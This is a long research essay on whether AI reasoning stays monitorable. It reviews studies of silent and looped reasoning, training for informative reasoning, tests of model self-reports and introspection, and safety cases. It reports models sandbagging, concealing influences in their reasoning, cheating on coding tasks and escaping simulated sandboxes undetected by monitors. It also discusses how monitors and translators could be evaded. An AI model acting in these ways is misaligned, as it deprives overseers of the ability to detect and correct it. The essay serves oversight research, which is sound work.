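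A falling monitor score can also be a measurement error, as OpenAI found with a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. Late in one training run, the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and most of the remaining "cases" were chance differences between the 30 samples taken with the intervention and the 30 taken without it. This made the monitor's score appear to drop. Guan and colleagues now use some of the samples to decide whether there is a real effect and score the monitor on the others. With this change, they had too few real cases to report a score for the late part of the run, and the apparent decline disappeared. They published the correction in April, so this error probably doesn't explain Astra's results.

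In its 10 November study, OpenAI looked for the causes of declining monitorability by measuring two proxies: how much a model can do without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. OpenAI linked gains in unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that the model was better at predicting text before its later training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

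OpenAI acknowledges that neither proxy measures monitorability directly. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that can omit something when told to may never do so unprompted. The two proxies roughly match the distinction between necessity and propensity. Models need to write out their reasoning on fewer tasks as they become able to do more without writing, and their habit of writing candidly becomes less dependable as they gain control over their text.

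The finding on perplexity is the most worrying, because developers have good reason to keep improving their base models. draganover collected further evidence that base models with lower perplexity do more without written reasoning. Written reasoning would therefore become less useful over time even for a developer that rejected every silent design. OpenAI similarly concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

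The result on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's December 2025 study, which found no material loss of monitorability over two large training runs. The earlier study measured what monitors could catch, while the later one measured how well models could control their text, so both results could be right if models were gaining an ability to control their text but seldom using it.

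### What the UK institute found

The AI Security Institute reported on 2 December that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated". The institute tests models before release, so its evidence doesn't depend on developers' own scores.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without written working. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

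The 40-minute figure may be inflated, because competition problems and their solutions circulate widely and the model may have seen some in training and recalled the answers without reasoning. A separate estimate gives the figure some support. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that on the broader set of tasks from *Think Fast*, an earlier study of unwritten reasoning, Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

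The institute also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but they struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, so monitors still have an advantage on long tasks. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

Another of its experiments tested actions-only monitoring, which overseers would have to rely on if written reasoning disappeared. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with 32% for an unnamed newer model and under 15% for earlier models. The version of Mythos tested was a pre-release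 one with its safeguards off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

Written reasoning and actions-only monitoring are therefore both getting weaker. A self-report that did no better than today's written reasoning on an easy test could still leave overseers worse off than they were in 2025. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

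### Silent reasoning in a small model

Only a few experiments have compared written and silent reasoning directly, and they used small models. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained four versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. One wrote its reasoning, one answered straight away, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned silently in the same way as Coconut. The silent versions learned to imitate written reasoning internally. SIM-CoT also had a separate decoder trained to turn each silent step back into words.

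For some questions, the researchers added a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the suggestion if it gave that answer only when the suggestion was there. Some versions rarely did this, so the researchers trained all of them to do it more often. A monitor then had to spot such cases without seeing the model's answer to the original question.

Some monitors read whatever text the model produced. Others were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal numbers. The table shows their results on datasets they weren't trained on. Each figure is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen case of reliance as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

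| Version of the model | Maths: text | Maths: probe | Everyday questions: text | Everyday questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Silent (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Silent (SIM-CoT) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Written reasoning helped in mathematics because it often contradicted the answer. On the main maths dataset, the last calculation did not match the final answer in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on the suggestion and in 4% of the others. On everyday questions, a model can find plausible support for almost any answer, and the mismatch rates were only 26% and 7%. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

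Ferreira and colleagues conclude that silent reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor, and that the task and the access to a model's internals matter more. The table mostly supports this for the behaviour they tested. But the written reasoning in mathematics was often only two short sums, and copying a suggested answer takes no planning, so the experiment couldn't show what overseers lose when a model silently plans something complicated. The probes were also trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they had to detect. Even then, the score of CODI's probe fell by 0.17 on new everyday questions, and SIM-CoT's fell close to chance.

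Attempts to translate silent steps into words are closer to a self-report. On the main mathematics dataset, a simple method that reads each hidden state as if the model were about to choose a token recovered enough numbers for a monitor to do as well as one reading written reasoning. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder didn't improve the scores. On everyday questions, the decoder kept producing the same empty pattern, beginning with "People". Training a component to put silent reasoning into words doesn't guarantee that the words will contain what an overseer needs.

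### Looped models

A looped model still writes its reasoning, so researchers can test whether extra silent computation makes that text less revealing. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this on the Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro normally runs its layers four times per token, and the researchers compared this with six and eight loops. As in the Dutch and Scottish experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, the prompts contained information that could decide the answer, and a monitor checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The score measured only recall, so false alarms did not lower it.

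On five of the eight tasks, more loops made little difference to what a monitor could learn from the reasoning. On the other three, more loops made the text less revealing when the researchers told the model to conceal what had influenced it. When the smaller model went from four loops to eight, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The reasoning didn't become consistently shorter, and changes in accuracy didn't explain the drop. In the examples the researchers examined, the model often relied openly on the suggested answer at four loops. With more loops, it was more likely to present the suggestion as a check on its own work or leave it out.

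This is the best-controlled evidence that looping itself can make written reasoning less revealing, because the model's parameters stayed the same. But it comes from one family of small models running more loops than they normally use, and the logic task had only 50 questions.

The researchers also tested Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, against six conventional models of similar size or depth. Without instructions to conceal anything, it averaged 81%, while the others ranged from 67% to 77%. When told to conceal, it scored 79%, near the top of the others' range. The models differ in training data and abilities as well as architecture, so the comparison can't show that looping is harmless. It does make it less likely that two loops are enough to ruin monitoring, which fits Korbak's view that architecture didn't cause Astra's decline. Wang and colleagues also cite a September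 2026 post by Nick Kuhn and others, who found that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

The measured loss from silent designs is small with a few loops and larger on some tasks with more loops. For a large model that does most of its planning silently, the nearest measurement is the gap between monitors that see everything and monitors that see only actions.

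### Making written reasoning more useful

Developers can already make reasoning easier to monitor by letting models write more of it. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model allowed to reason for longer could perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was much easier to monitor. They call the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax".

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write more informative reasoning. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and answer. The method divides each answer's probability given its own reasoning by its average probability across all the reasoning written for that prompt. The reward is the logarithm of this ratio, adjusted for the answer's length. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the ratio is 4 and the reward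 is positive. If the reasoning doesn't change the answer's probability, the reward is zero.

A model could game this by giving words private meanings, so the method also penalises the model when a given piece of reasoning starts leading to different answers. The training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

The researchers first tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they had trained to reason more briefly. That training had made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost quality, as judged by another model, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost quality.

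They also retrained a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning had stopped revealing when it cheated on programming tasks. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while the false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the model was rewarded simply for writing more, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so length wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

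Removing the penalty on private meanings raised recall from 37.4% to 54.5%, but it also raised false alarms from 3.9% to 20.1%. OpenAI's score, which multiplies recall by the share of honest runs that raise no alarm, would favour the version without the penalty, at about 0.44 against 0.36. Few overseers would prefer that version if cheating were rare and they had to investigate a fifth of all honest runs. A developer comparing self-reports with written reasoning should therefore publish recall and the false alarm rate as well as the combined score.

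A monitor that misses more than 60% of cheating is still a poor safeguard, and nobody has shown that this training would reverse the decline in a model as capable as Astra. But the results do mean that a replacement should meet a higher standard. Self-reports should be compared with the most informative written reasoning that the developer could get from the model at a reasonable cost. If a developer trains a model to reason as briefly as possible and then finds that self-reports do as well as the text that remains, it has compared them with reasoning that its own training made worse.

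## What would a self-report have to prove before it could replace written reasoning?

Comparing monitoring scores can show whether monitors catch as much misbehaviour with self-reports as with written reasoning on a given set of tests. It doesn't show why the reports were right, so it gives little reason to expect them to be right on other tasks. Relying on a self-report means assuming, among other things, that it is true, that it leaves out nothing important and that the model was willing to be honest. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

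Suppose a coding agent that reasons silently has to choose between two libraries for reading data files. It installs one, and when a developer asks why, it replies, "I chose this library because it was faster."

### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for deciding whether a model's description of its own internal state comes from introspection: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

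Accuracy means that the description is true. The agent claims that the library is faster and that it chose the library for its speed. A developer can check the first claim by timing the library, but testing the second requires ground truth about why the agent made the choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and others that provided this kind of ground truth. The researchers trained models to choose products on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five features. The training data showed the choices but never the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature and compared the answers with the weights that best explained the models' new choices.

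A tester could do the same with libraries, using random weights for speed, size, age and licence. The agent would pass if the weights it reported matched the ones behind its choices much more closely than the guesses of a model without the training. But this tests whether the agent knows its lasting preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues observed, whereas an overseer usually wants to know about a single decision.

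A self-report is grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model may, for example, correctly call itself a transformer only because it was trained to, without examining anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, recommends testing self-reports by intervention. If a model claims that a piece of information drove its decision, researchers should replace that information inside the model and see whether the decision changes.

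To check an agent's claim that it chose a library for its speed, testers would find where the model represents the two libraries' speeds and swap them. If the agent then picks the other library, speed did matter. They would also remove the speed information, so the choice has to depend on something else, and ask again. An agent that still cites speed is giving a stock answer, even if that answer was true the first time. The agent passes if both its choice and its explanation follow the change.

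Outsiders can run a rougher version by editing the libraries' documentation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to suggest edits to a text that would change their own decisions about it, and larger models did this better. One style of prompt led to smaller edits that agreed more closely with human reasons but were less likely to change the decision. So it would prove little if experienced programmers found the agent's explanation convincing.

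*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of this kind don't suit self-explanations, and warns that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. Testers can reduce this influence by recording the agent's choice before asking about it, although an agent that expects the question might still choose differently.

Internality rules out self-reports that a model infers from what it has already written. If the agent's code contains the comment "fast parser", the agent could guess that speed was its reason, just as any reader could. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, prevent this by keeping the visible text fixed. They alter the model's hidden state at one of ten positions, or at none, and ask the model which position, if any, was altered. They score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no earlier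 answer text to draw on.

An overseer doesn't strictly need internality, since a report inferred from the log can be correct. But another model could make the same inference, so the report would add nothing to the log. Singh and colleagues call the stronger condition privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way nobody could recover from the input alone. They re-examined two earlier introspection experiments and found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models reporting on themselves.

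The library test therefore needs a second model of similar ability, which would receive the same task and log and guess why the agent made its choice. The agent passes if its own reports are right more often than the second model's guesses, especially where the log suggests the wrong reason. Testers can also check whether the explanation helps someone predict what the agent will do next, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). For example, a judge who has read the agent's answer should predict its choice better than one who hasn't when the faster library has a restrictive licence.

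Metacognitive representation means that the model registers its state as its own before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" without having recognised anything beforehand. Lindsey tested this criterion only indirectly. Singh and colleagues explain why accuracy alone can't establish it. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain internal numbers became large enough might be very reliable without amounting to introspection.

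Whether a model introspects depends on this difference, but an overseer could use such a rule as people use smoke alarms. The risk is that the rule responds to a cue that usually but not always accompanies the fact. Singh and colleagues tested for this with prompts that told models to be obsessed with a concept, while leaving their internal states alone. The models often reported that someone had altered those states anyway. Zou and colleagues doubt that models have only a general sense that something is odd, because random alterations of the same size produced no more reports than no alteration.

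Overseers don't have to settle that dispute, but they need tests in which the cue suggests a different reason from the one that decided the choice. An agent that cites speed whenever the documentation contains a speed comparison will often be right, because speed often decides the choice. Testers should include tasks where the speed figures are prominent but the licence decided the choice. If the agent cites the licence, it has passed the part of this criterion that matters for oversight.

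### What else an overseer needs

Even if speed did influence the agent, it may also have read a web page where an attacker recommended the library, and it might not have chosen the library for speed alone. In that case, the agent's answer is accurate and grounded, but it omits the fact a security team most needs.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated test for this kind of omission. A language model suggests factors that might affect a decision, and the system varies each one in the input. It then looks for factors that clearly change the tested model's decisions but that the model rarely mentions. The researchers built the test for written reasoning and found such a factor in loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. With the coding agent, testers could add and remove the recommendation, reorder the libraries and change their makers' names. The agent's reports are complete enough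 if they mention every factor that shifts its choice by more than an amount fixed beforehand. This test can only find factors that the testers vary. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone can't show that a model has no hidden objectives or deceptive reasoning.

A one-line reason may also leave out most of a long computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a judge to score written reasoning on coverage, meaning whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its answer, and separately on whether a person can follow it. A self-report would normally be easy to follow, and it could also get full marks for coverage, because a model can invent a complete argument afterwards that leads from the speed figures to the chosen library.

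When reasoning is silent, testers have to look inside the model to check whether its account covers the steps that mattered. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) discusses intervening on hidden states to test whether a step is necessary or sufficient for the result. If an agent took 200 silent steps and altering step 120 changes its choice of library, its account should explain what happened at that step. The account passes if it covers the steps that made a difference, on computations as long as those the agent will carry out in real work, because a good record on ten-step choices would be weak evidence that the agent can describe a thousand-step plan.

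Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing self-reports with what other methods reveal about a model's internals. For example, if a probe detects that the agent compared licences just before its choice but detects no comparison of speeds, testers should doubt an explanation that cites speed. A developer who could check every report this way would hardly need the reports. More realistically, the developer would check a sample thoroughly and, if those reports proved accurate, trust the rest. The sample would have to resemble the agent's real work, including its rare and difficult parts.

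Stability means the answer doesn't depend on how the question is asked. Barez and colleagues recommend rewording the question and repeating it with little randomness in the model's output. Zou and colleagues' results show why this matters, since the models' accuracy varied with how positions were labelled. Google's Gemma-3-12B located 84% of the alterations when the ten positions were labelled with digits in order, but only 39% when the labels were number words in shuffled order. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly reported that nothing had changed in 97% of the unaltered runs with one set of labels, but in 13% with another.

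Testers should ask leading questions as well as neutral ones, because models can be biased towards confirming whatever a question suggests. If an agent says in response to an open question that it chose a software library for its speed, it should answer no to "Was the licence the deciding factor?" A model can still pass this test by repeating a false explanation consistently.

The agent's confidence in its explanations should be calibrated. Of the explanations it gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should prove correct when testers intervene. Testers have to ask specifically how sure the agent is of its reason for a choice, because it may be certain that the library is faster but much less certain that it chose the library for its speed. Good calibration would help an overseer decide which explanations to investigate.

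All these tests assume that the agent is trying to answer honestly. Testing that assumption requires giving the agent something to gain by misleading the developer, such as a reward for using a library that its instructions forbid. The agent passes if it admits the real reason for its choice as often as it does when it has nothing to gain.

### From the tests to a safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes one for models that reason in writing. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning, then that a monitor would detect any dangerous reasoning the text makes possible. Schulz's example of such a danger is a model that copies itself to an outside server.

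To support the claim that the model is harmless without text, testers run the usual tests of dangerous capabilities while preventing it from reasoning in writing. They may overestimate its silent ability if it puts its working into the answer, and underestimate that ability if it deliberately does badly or isn't allowed to write filler tokens, which can let a model do more computation. To support the claim about detection, they test whether the model can get dangerous reasoning past the monitor, even when prompts explain the monitoring and suggest ways to evade it.

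Schulz allows written reasoning to omit harmless thoughts or include reasons the model never used, as long as the model can't work out a dangerous plan without revealing it there. Written reasoning could therefore fail several of the tests for self-reports and still support the safety case.

Latent reasoning removes the first half of this argument, the claim that the model is harmless without text. When testers stop a standard model from reasoning in text, it can do less, and the developer hopes the lost abilities include the dangerous ones. When a model does all its planning silently, stopping the text removes almost none of its abilities. Such a model can plan an escape without writing if it can plan one at all. If it can't, the developer can argue that it is incapable of escaping, and doesn't need to monitor its reasoning to show this.

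With only a few loops, the loss is partial, and the developer can measure it with the same capability tests. Forcing a silent model to turn its hidden states into words and back would not restore the claim, because Sheffield and colleagues' proposed rule for readable steps excludes such text.

If self-reports replace the written reasoning, the whole argument depends on detection. The developer would have to show that whenever the model has silently planned something dangerous, its report reveals the plan. A report that mentions no dangerous plan is only as reliable as the evidence that the model would have disclosed one. Written reasoning could be incomplete in many ways without weakening Schulz's argument, but a self-report could omit the dangerous plan itself.

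The developer would also have to require a report before every action that is hard to undo. If the agent chose a library that contained malicious code, an explanation of that choice comes too late once the code has run.

Schulz also describes a deference safety case, in which the developer trusts one AI system's judgement that another is safe. This is the hardest of the four types Schulz discusses, because the developer needs evidence that the judging system is both competent and trustworthy. Relying on self-reports is similar, except that the model judges itself. The tests of accuracy, completeness and coverage would provide evidence of its competence, while candour is part of its trustworthiness.

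Schulz suggests training a separate model to translate silent reasoning into text. The translator would have less reason to protect the original model than that model would itself, and the developer could reserve it for high-stakes cases. But the original model might learn to deceive the translator or collude with it. Schulz also says that distinguishing faithful translations from ones that only sound plausible is an open problem. Most of the tests for self-reports would also apply to the translations.

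For the coding agent, a limited safety case might still work. The agent would have to give its reasons before installing anything. The developer would test the agent on realistic tasks to measure how often it disclosed an attacker's recommendation or another forbidden reason, both in ordinary cases and when it stood to gain by hiding that reason. A separate program would scan each library for malicious code, so an omission from the agent's explanation would not be enough to cause serious harm. A better scan would reduce how much the developer needed to rely on the agent's explanations.

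Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls for companies to publish what kind of evidence they would require from stress tests of designs that allow much more latent reasoning. For self-reports, a developer would have to state the tests and the passing results before running the tests, so that it couldn't drop a requirement after its model failed it.

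## How accurate are models' reports of their own processing so far?

Researchers have run parts of these tests, mostly on ordinary transformers with no long silent reasoning to describe. They usually give a model a known internal state and ask the model to report it, so that they can check the report. Some of the reports clearly depend on the model's internal state. But success rates are often low, and rewording the question or changing the model's training can raise or lower them severalfold.

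### Planting an idea

Lindsey used a method called concept injection. To inject the concept of bread, for example, a researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its hidden state just before it answers. The researcher then subtracts the average hidden state for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The result is a list of numbers that represents bread in particular. The researcher adds these numbers to the model's hidden state at one layer during a later, unrelated conversation, whose text contains no sign of the change.

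In that later conversation, the researcher tells the model that half of the trials will include an injected thought, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. A second model grades the reply. The reply succeeds only if it is coherent, claims an injected thought before mentioning the word, and names the right thought. Requiring the claim to come first rules out replies in which the model writes "bread" and then infers the injection from its own text.

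Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 concepts, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% is a best case because Lindsey chose the layer and injection strength that worked best. Sometimes the model denied detecting a concept that was clearly influencing its reply. With "ocean" injected, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

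Opus 4.1 did much worse when nobody explained the experiment to it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without. Only two of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Overseers investigating an incident would often be unable to give the model a similar explanation, because they wouldn't know what to tell it to look for.

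Even a successful report may be partly invented. Opus 4.1 described one injected idea as "overly intense", but Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named its topic.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested reports about intentions, which are closer to what overseers want to know. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the transcript as though the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey retroactively injected the matching concept just before the word, the model tended to say it had meant to write it. So the model was drawing on its earlier internal state and not just on the text. But it was also wrong, since it had never chosen the word.

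### How detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the injection test on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with 500 concepts. The standard model detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses some true reports.

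The altered model was much better at detecting that a concept had been injected than at naming it. It detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of injected trials, which was fewer than half of the trials in which it detected an injection. Macar and colleagues found that detection and naming rely on largely separate parts of the network. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect an anomaly but cannot tell what it is.

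The ability also depends on training unrelated to introspection. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, another open model, Macar and colleagues traced the ability to a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone didn't produce it. A developer would therefore have to measure the accuracy of self-reports again after each round of training, whatever its purpose.

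In the September 2026 ten-position test by Zou and colleagues, Qwen3-4B named the right position in 54% of altered runs, LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, averaged across the different labels, compared with 10% for guessing. In unaltered runs, the same models wrongly reported an alteration 11%, 37% and 12% of the time. These figures probably overstate how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials.

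Zou and colleagues traced the reports to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported any change. One or two others helped select the position it reported. When the researchers redirected those one or two heads to a different position, that position became the model's most common answer. This is strong evidence that the reports come from the model's internal state. It also means a fault in one or two components can make a report wrong.

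### The sceptical reading

Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, the statements "someone altered my internal state" and "my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. A model that recognised only that its state was unusual would therefore get the same score as one that recognised that someone had altered it. Singh and colleagues separate the two by using prompts that tell a model to be obsessed with a concept.

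Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey had found in Claude when they could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, but they also labeled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose injection far too often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its internal state.

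In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, the prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its own knowledge persisted in its internal processing. Llama-3-70B chose the correct one of three classes in 46% of cases. A simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct in 50%.

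They conclude that the evidence so far doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense, where one part of the model represents what another part is doing. This is narrower than their paper's title might suggest, and they don't claim that models lack introspection. They accept that injection experiments test for privileged access, since nobody could find the injected concept by reading the prompt. They think training could probably teach models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria, so part of the dispute is over how to define introspection.

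Relying on anomalies poses a more serious problem for oversight. A model can detect a planted idea partly because the idea doesn't belong in the conversation. If a coding agent decides to cheat on a difficult task, the decision follows from the task, and the agent's internal state may contain nothing unusual. A high detection rate for planted ideas would therefore be weak evidence of how often a model would report its own plans.

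### When the answer leaves out what the model registered

Lindsey kept injecting the concept while the model replied. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped injecting before they questioned the model, which makes their experiment more like an interview about finished reasoning. They altered the internal state of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They had fixed the wording of that exchange in advance, so the text held no clue. When they then asked whether an injection had occurred, the model could find out only from the earlier internal results in its cache.

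When asked directly, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so its answer barely differed between the two cases. The researchers also read the intermediate layers as though each were the last, to see which answer the model was heading towards. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three.

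When the researchers gave the model a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after they injected a concept and to only 0.8% without an injection. They tried 24 combinations of question and background document, and scored each by averaging the model's accuracy on trials with and without an injection. The scores ranged from about chance to 84%. The best combination paired a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient with a page of meaningless filler text. The model might have answered that question correctly just because the concept was still active, without recognising that anyone had planted it.

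Interview techniques that worked well on one model did not reliably work on another. The explanatory document helped Qwen2.5-72B but cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Results also varied by concept. When the model had to pick the concept from a list of nine, the reading of an intermediate layer identified programming 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread.

*Latent Introspection* gives overseers a reason to distrust a model's denials, because a model can carry information about its earlier state and still answer "no" when asked about it, even with no incentive to hide it. A developer with access to the intermediate layers could learn more by reading those layers than by asking the model. But the researchers knew which signal to look for because they had planted it.

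### Reporting what a choice depended on

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran the experiment with 100 imaginary people. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each person. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats. They gave each feature of a flat, such as ceiling height, a random weight between −100 and +100. To generate his choices, they multiplied each feature by its weight, added up the results, and picked the flat with the higher total.

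The researchers estimated the real weights from 5,000 new choices. They asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer them by looking back at their choices.

The reported weights correlated with the real ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means no relation. For the original models, which had never seen the training choices, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense about what people like in a flat can't explain the result. When Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on accurate reports for half of the imaginary people and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to .74 and .75. The highest correlation on record in studies of people describing their own choices is about .80.

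A correlation of .74 still leaves a lot of room for error, since it means the reports account for about 55% of the variation in the real weights (.74 squared). At the original correlation of .54, they account for 29%.

The main objection is that a model may be recalling a stored fact instead of observing its own processing. Training on Macbeth's choices could have taught the model to favour high ceilings and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who favours them. The model could then give the right answer without examining any decision. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

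Their last experiment somewhat weakens the objection. They asked the models questions about 100 new characters whose preferences they had never trained. Training in accurate reporting raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned more than a particular set of numbers. But the models might also have stored descriptions of their ordinary preferences.

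The difference between reporting actual processing and reporting from a stored description of habits matters most when a model does something out of character. Suppose an agent solves every problem in a set honestly except one, whose answer it copies from a file. If it reports from a stored description of its habits, it will say it solved that problem too, and only that report will be wrong. To rule this out, researchers would have to make the model base a single choice on something unusual and check whether its report changed accordingly.

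### When asking changes the state

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether asking a model about its state changes that state. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to measure four mood-like states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) from the model's internal numbers. After every turn, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, then removed the question before continuing the conversation.

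The ratings barely followed the states they were supposed to describe. The researchers compared ratings with probe readings for 32 combinations of model and state. Where they found a clear positive link, the reading taken before the question explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. A reading taken after the question, just before the model answered, explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell.

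Asking the introspective question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as far, so the shift comes from turning to a new task rather than from introspection in particular. The cache may still hold traces of the earlier state, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed, but the model's ratings mostly followed the new state.

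The ratings had some connection to the model's internals. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's internal state towards happiness, for example, its happiness rating usually rose. But a rating was more strongly linked to the matching state than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

The probes provide less reliable ground truth than a planted concept. The researchers checked the probes by using them to steer the models' replies, and an outside judge model could usually identify the direction. But a probe for "wellbeing" is still a researcher's interpretation of a pattern of numbers, and a mood rating is very different from an account of a plan. The result still suggests saving a model's internal state before interviewing it, as a precaution, so that investigators can compare that state with the model's answers.

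### Training on facts that a computer can check

Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) looked for something in models as checkable as limb position, rather than moods or motives, and found it in mixture-of-experts designs. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

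In a typical question, the model has to name the expert that layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. If each layer has 256 experts, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The computer records the true answer, so no one needs to plant an idea or interpret a probe to check the model's report. Other questions cover which word the model ranked third most likely, how uncertain it was, or at which layer it settled on its prediction.

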